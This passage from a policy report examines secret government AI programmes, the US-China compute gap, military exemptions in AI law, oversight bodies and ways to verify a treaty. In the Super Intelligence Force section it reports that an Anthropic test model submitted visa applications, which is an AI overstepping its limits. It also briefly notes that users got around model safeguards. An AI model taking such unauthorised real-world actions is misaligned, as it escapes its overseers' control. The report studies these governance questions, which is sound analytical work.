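
Neither CSET study includes classified documents. The PLA published these notices partly to reach companies that had never worked for it, and it would be unlikely to advertise a secret frontier model this way. It could instead invite a trusted supplier or order a state laboratory to build one. McFaul and colleagues note that companies that do well on public contracts can later win contracts that the PLA never announces.

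Other researchers also can't easily check the findings. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on China's access to American chips, and evidence of a secret government model would strengthen their case. But they write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models.

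### How China's models and chips compare

China's best public models are several months behind the American frontier. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited an Epoch AI estimate that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023.

The House Homeland Security Committee says the assumption of a safe six-month gap "no longer holds" in areas such as hacking. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That is a serious security problem, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and cheaply remove its safeguards. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier, and American companies had released newer models since. The comparison therefore suggests that China was about five months behind in hacking.

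The difference in computing capacity is larger. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI estimates the United States acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the capacity but 18% of the chips, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

China's 10% share would be about 2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025. The chips China bought legally or made itself, plus the median estimate for smuggled chips, total almost 1.9 million. Most of these chips probably belong to companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that its "China" category does not mean government ownership.

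China's known data centres are also smaller than the largest American ones. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI puts another Chinese site, in Ulanqab, at 123,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's site in New Carlisle.

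### How much room a secret programme would have

The formula for a secret American laboratory also applies to a Chinese one. If the largest training run in early 2026 used four times as much compute as Grok 3, it would have occupied about 460,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. The table shows how much more efficient a secret Chinese programme's methods would have to be than the best public ones, depending on the programme's share of the country's 2 million H100-equivalents.

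| Share of China's capacity | H100-equivalents | To match the best public models | To be one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 23-fold, or 2.9 years of public progress | 280-fold, or 5.1 years |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2.3-fold, or 0.8 years | 28-fold, or 3 years |
| 30% | 600,000 | No advantage needed | 9-fold, or 2 years |

The Chinese state has enough chips for a large programme if it is willing to take them from companies. A programme with 10% of China's computing capacity could come close to the American frontier, but a long lead would still require a major secret advance in methods. This calculation overstates what China could do because it treats the chips as interchangeable, when many are weak, of different makes and spread among many owners.

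Taking 30% would probably also have visible effects, because Chinese companies would have fewer chips for training and their public models would fall further behind American ones. Zhipu's progress in 2026 shows no sign of this, although distillation from American models could hide some of this slowdown.

A secret Chinese model could be ahead of every public Chinese model and still behind the best public American ones. For example, if public Chinese models are seven months behind public American ones, and the PLA gets Zhipu's models three months before their release, the PLA would still be four months behind the American models.

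Experts disagree about whether Beijing would want such a programme. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a tool, not to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposite, citing a 2017 government plan that includes research on general AI. That plan is public, and even if Beijing wants AGI, it could support the companies already working on it instead of running a secret military project.

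### The complex near Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that a huge military construction site southwest of Beijing could hide a data centre for training AGI. This is Webster's personal opinion.

The Financial Times reported on the site in January 2025, using images from the satellite company Planet Labs. Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025), AsiaNews (2025) and DefenseMirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* summarise its findings.

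| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The site covers about 1,500 acres, 30 km from Beijing | Satellite images |
| It has deep excavations and at least 100 cranes | Satellite images |
| Passageways may connect several underground facilities | A former government analyst's reading of the images, who said more data was needed |
| It will be a wartime command centre | The view of US officials, who may have secret evidence |
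| It could contain an AGI data centre | Webster's inference from its size, security and location |

Webster points out that the complex has room for a single very large data centre, which would train a model more efficiently than several far apart. The site's official purpose would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly hide their heat. These features would suit a data centre, but a command centre would also need space, security and underground rooms. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a covert programme would try to conceal any.

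A data center large enough to train a frontier model would be hard to hide. The Ulanqab site's computing equipment can draw 221 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the 460,000 H100-equivalents needed to match the largest training run of early 2026 would draw about 830 megawatts, slightly more than San Diego uses on average. The site would need large power lines and substations, and its chips would still give off heat if they were underground.

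A lake could absorb only some of the heat. Each square metre of open water gives off very roughly an extra 20 to 50 watts for every degree above its usual temperature. If the site released 830 megawatts into a one-square-kilometre lake, the water would have to warm by more than 15°C to shed the heat, and infrared satellites could detect that.

A small AI centre is much more plausible. A hall with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 18 megawatts, which would be easier to explain at a huge command centre. The hall would have about 2% of the computing capacity used for that training run, but it could run DeepSeek or Qwen for thousands of officers.

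## What the gap means for governance

Most AI law applies to the companies that build and sell AI, so it affects military and intelligence agencies only through the products they buy. If agencies get commercial models months after the public does, rules for companies still shape much of what the agencies use. Those rules matter less if officials get models a few weeks before the public, and hardly at all if an agency has secretly trained its own frontier model.

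### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, the products that developers build around models. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. For the largest, usually those trained with more than 10^25 operations, developers must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act's *Article 2 Scope* exempts AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether that is an army or a private contractor. The exemption also covers systems outside the EU whose output people in the EU use only for those purposes, such as an American program that sends target information to an air base in Germany.

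The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law, deals with systems that have more than one use.

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army uses a targeting system built only for armies | No |
| An army uses a system sold for civilian purposes | Not to the army's use |
| A company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, to the company, but not to the army's use |
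| Police borrow a military system, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |

Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which is not. For example, an intelligence service and a police force might use the same software to follow the same suspect.

The exemption mentions only systems, so a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for that model even if an army also buys it. Those duties would not normally apply to a model that an agency trains for its own use, because it never goes on the market. An agency with 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site could therefore pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about a month without taking on any duty under the Act.

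The Act also exempts research and testing before release, so it is unclear how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that companies signing the EU's voluntary code of practice must describe how they have used a model to develop other models. European regulators could learn something about undisclosed models this way, but intelligence agencies do not sign the code.

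### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written an international treaty on AI. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) contains three exemptions, which the final treaty keeps:

- **National security.** Countries don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions.
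- **National defence.** The treaty doesn't cover it at all.
- **Research.** The treaty leaves out systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

An intelligence agency's surveillance software is therefore subject to a condition, while an army's targeting software is not. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exemption blanket because it applies regardless of what type of organisation does the work.

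The treaty has little legal force so far. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026, and the treaty needs five to take effect. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

Armies must still obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians no matter what software selects the target. But those laws don't require anyone to publish a model's test results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey because governments often don't publish their military AI rules, and outsiders can't tell whether a government has unpublished rules or none at all.

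### American rules and congressional committees

The main American rules for national security AI come from the president. The White House memorandum of June 2026, which replaced a Biden-era one, requires AI to be reliable and controllable, holds commanders and agency heads accountable, and forbids censorship and unlawful surveillance. It ordered a more detailed policy, with reporting requirements, within 90 days, but it mentions no report to Congress. To keep a contractor that has repeatedly violated the policy, an agency must report the exception to two of the president's advisers.

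The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a system in battle, but it also prevents suppliers from stopping uses they consider dangerous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

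A separate Pentagon directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review such weapons before development and again before use. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed this review. In 2023 it would not say whether that was still true. Since 2025 it has had to notify the congressional defence committees when it waives the directive, including which weapon the waiver covers, why and for how long.

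Members of Congress can see much more than the public. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the armed services and appropriations committees oversee secret Pentagon programmes. For the most sensitive of these programmes, the defence secretary can limit some details to the committees' leading members. Only a handful of legislators might know about a secret frontier model, and they could not ask an outside scientist whether it was safe.

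Access to a programme is also of limited use without test results. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. A committee that heard only how many targets Maven had helped to strike would not learn this. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of 268 major weapons systems.

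### Which rules would still apply

| Position of the agencies | Rules for companies | Main controls on agencies | What the rules could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind on models | Cover the original model | Purchasing rules, weapons reviews, laws of war | How agencies adapt and use the model |
| Slightly ahead on access | Apply mainly at public release | Limits on who can use the model and for what | What officials do with it before release |
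| Secretly far ahead | Almost none apply | Congressional committees, the Constitution, laws of war | The model's existence |

The blind spot is easiest to see when agencies are behind publicly available AI. Suppose a company sells a model in Europe and carefully tests the public version. An army then gets a version that refuses fewer requests and connects it to a database of possible targets. The model misreads a report, and the army bombs the wrong house. The company's European regulator has authority over the model, but not over the army's system, where the mistake happened. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that rules written for older autonomous weapons don't work well for systems like this, which can make it unclear who was responsible for a decision.

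If an agency were secretly far ahead, better rules for companies would do almost nothing. Congress would need to require reports on the agency's training runs and give someone outside the project the power to stop a run.

### Agencies that both test models and exploit them

Early access helps with defence. An official who uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in a water company's software can get the flaw repaired before criminals have the same model. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for this kind of work.

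But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and unrepaired flaws help it do so. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Hackers stole the NSA's tool and published it, and in May 2017 other attackers built it into WannaCry, a program that hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had warned Microsoft by then, but many users had not installed the fix.

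The US government, including the NSA, has a process for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. AI could greatly increase the number of these decisions. If a model found 1,000 serious flaws in 30 days and officials kept 2% of them secret, they would have 20 new ways into other people's computers. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody outside the process could check the real ones.

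Outsiders can't check the order's classified hacking tests either. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn what to try. These reasons apply less to the scores. Britain's AI Security Institute published how Mythos and GPT-5.5 compared without giving away the answers. The American government could do the same, and could let cleared experts from outside the NSA examine the questions.

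A tester that doesn't conduct hacking operations would have less reason to keep flaws secret. The Commerce Department's testing centre could take that role, although it would still need the NSA's knowledge of how real attacks work.

### Three options for undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute worries instead that officials know too little about what companies have. It notes that the government cannot see what some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have built because they have never released a model. It also argues that a foreign spy who stole an undisclosed model would have better hacking tools than the American agencies defending against them.

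The institute proposes three ways to close the gap. The objections in the table are not the institute's own.

| Option | What companies would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the voluntary scheme | Give agencies access to a model as soon as it matches or beats the company's best | A company with something to hide could decline |
| Require access | Do the same under a presidential order | A court might find that the president needs a new law, and more copies would mean more chances of theft |
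| Require or invite regular reports | Send agencies test scores, security weaknesses and the computing power used for undisclosed models, perhaps monthly | Officials would depend on the company's own figures and could not use the model for defence |

All three options would use the classified hacking tests to decide which models count. This has two weaknesses. A model improves throughout training, so a company might have a new "best" model every few days and no clear point at which to report it. The tests could also miss a model that is unusually dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking. The institute accepts that biology and other fields will need similar tests.

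Regular reports would be the easiest first step, because they create no new copies of the model and give the NSA no new hacking tool. Access would be more useful once a report showed a large jump in ability. All three options would inform the government but not the public, and the first two would extend officials' lead over everyone else. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring that its committees get the same reports.

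### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October 2026, also focuses on what companies tell the government. It adopted its charter on October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the group. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, is to build a system for companies to report break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. If a classified military model did something similar, no announced part of the scheme would require the Pentagon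 to report it.

Michael's position could create a conflict of interest, because the companies that report their failures to him also sell models to his department. But the Pentagon runs those models and needs to know quickly when one is unsafe.

The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its work builds on an accord that AI executives signed in September. When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

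### Military computing in a treaty

An international agreement to limit AI would be weak if it left out military computing, because a government could relabel a data centre as military instead of hiding its chips. The United States may have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If it called a tenth of them military, 2.7 million would fall outside the agreement, more than the 1.9 million that the largest training run of early 2027 is projected to use. That is also 27 times the capacity of the largest disguised site that researchers have considered plausible.

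Governments have good reasons to resist inspections. An inspector might copy a model, learn which countries an agency is spying on or leave behind a device that helps an enemy break in. Baker and colleagues accept that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They suggest methods designed to reveal as little as possible, such as sealed devices that analyse a data centre's activity and report only whether that activity follows the rules.

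One of their methods resembles an audit:

1. The government declares what its chips have been doing.
2. Trusted computers repeat a sample of that work to check the declaration.
3. Power meters and other sensors show how much work the chips could have done in total.
4. Inspectors compare the total with the declared amount.

For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the declared work accounts for only 2.5 × 10^26, inspectors could tell without reading secret documents that 10^26 operations were missing. That would be enough to train about five models the size of GPT-4.

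Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. Interviews and whistleblower protections could begin sooner.

The proposals apply to the use of thousands of chips for several months. They would not cover a small model that identifies radars, so armed forces might accept them more readily. But a treaty of this kind would also not limit many of the specialised systems in which armies are most likely to be ahead.

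### Safety inside a secret project

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outside users found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but a classified model would have no outside users. Its developers could be as cut off from outside experts as Malcolm Williamson was at GCHQ.

Staff in a secret programme would also have fewer people they could warn. They can lawfully go to an inspector general or an intelligence committee, but may go to prison for telling a newspaper, whereas an engineer at a company can go to a regulator or, at some personal risk, a journalist.

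Safety is also an argument for secrecy. If a dangerous model leaks, its developers can't take it back, and publishing a training method could help a hostile government build its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report that companies may be unable to protect their models from the most capable states without government help. A secret project might also face less commercial pressure to release a model early, but more pressure to beat a rival country.

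Much of this conflict disappears if a project keeps its model and methods secret but shares its warnings with people who can act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but recommends a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to block a new training run. Staff could raise formal objections through a representative who keeps their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each objection.

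Current whistleblower law may not fit AI well, because it can require a "substantial and specific danger", and an engineer may know only that a disaster has become more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would reduce the chance of a disaster.

The project would also test its models at set intervals. In 2025 OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's used a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, those rules would trigger tests about every three, seven and nine months, respectively. A secret project that suddenly caught up with the companies would need more frequent tests.

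### The missile gap

False beliefs about a rival's secret weapons have driven policy before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union ahead. In 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

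President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found few signs of Soviet missile bases. But he could not show his critics photographs from secret flights, and the planes had covered only part of the country. Satellites later photographed much of the rest. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and historians now think that only about four were ready, at a time when the United States had dozens.

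The correction came too late to stop the missile build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, yet the following month Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The real gap favoured America and was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

Some of the same conditions exist in AI. The best evidence is secret, and contractors, agencies and politicians can all gain from a frightening estimate. In his strategy, Hegseth already accepts "imperfect alignment" in order to move faster. If Chinese planners wrongly believed that the Pentagon was ten years ahead, they might cut safety tests to catch up. Americans who believed the same thing might see little need to regulate AI companies, because they would assume the government could handle anything the companies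 built.

The comparison has limits. Anyone can test public AI models, which gives both countries a starting point that they lacked for missiles in 1957. But satellites, which can count missile launchers, can't measure what a model can do, so a mistaken belief about AI could be harder to correct. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA still thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get a bomb in 1953.

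Talks between the United States and China have done little to reduce this uncertainty. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Even a written agreement of this kind would not require either country to reveal what its military models can do or how many chips it uses to train them.
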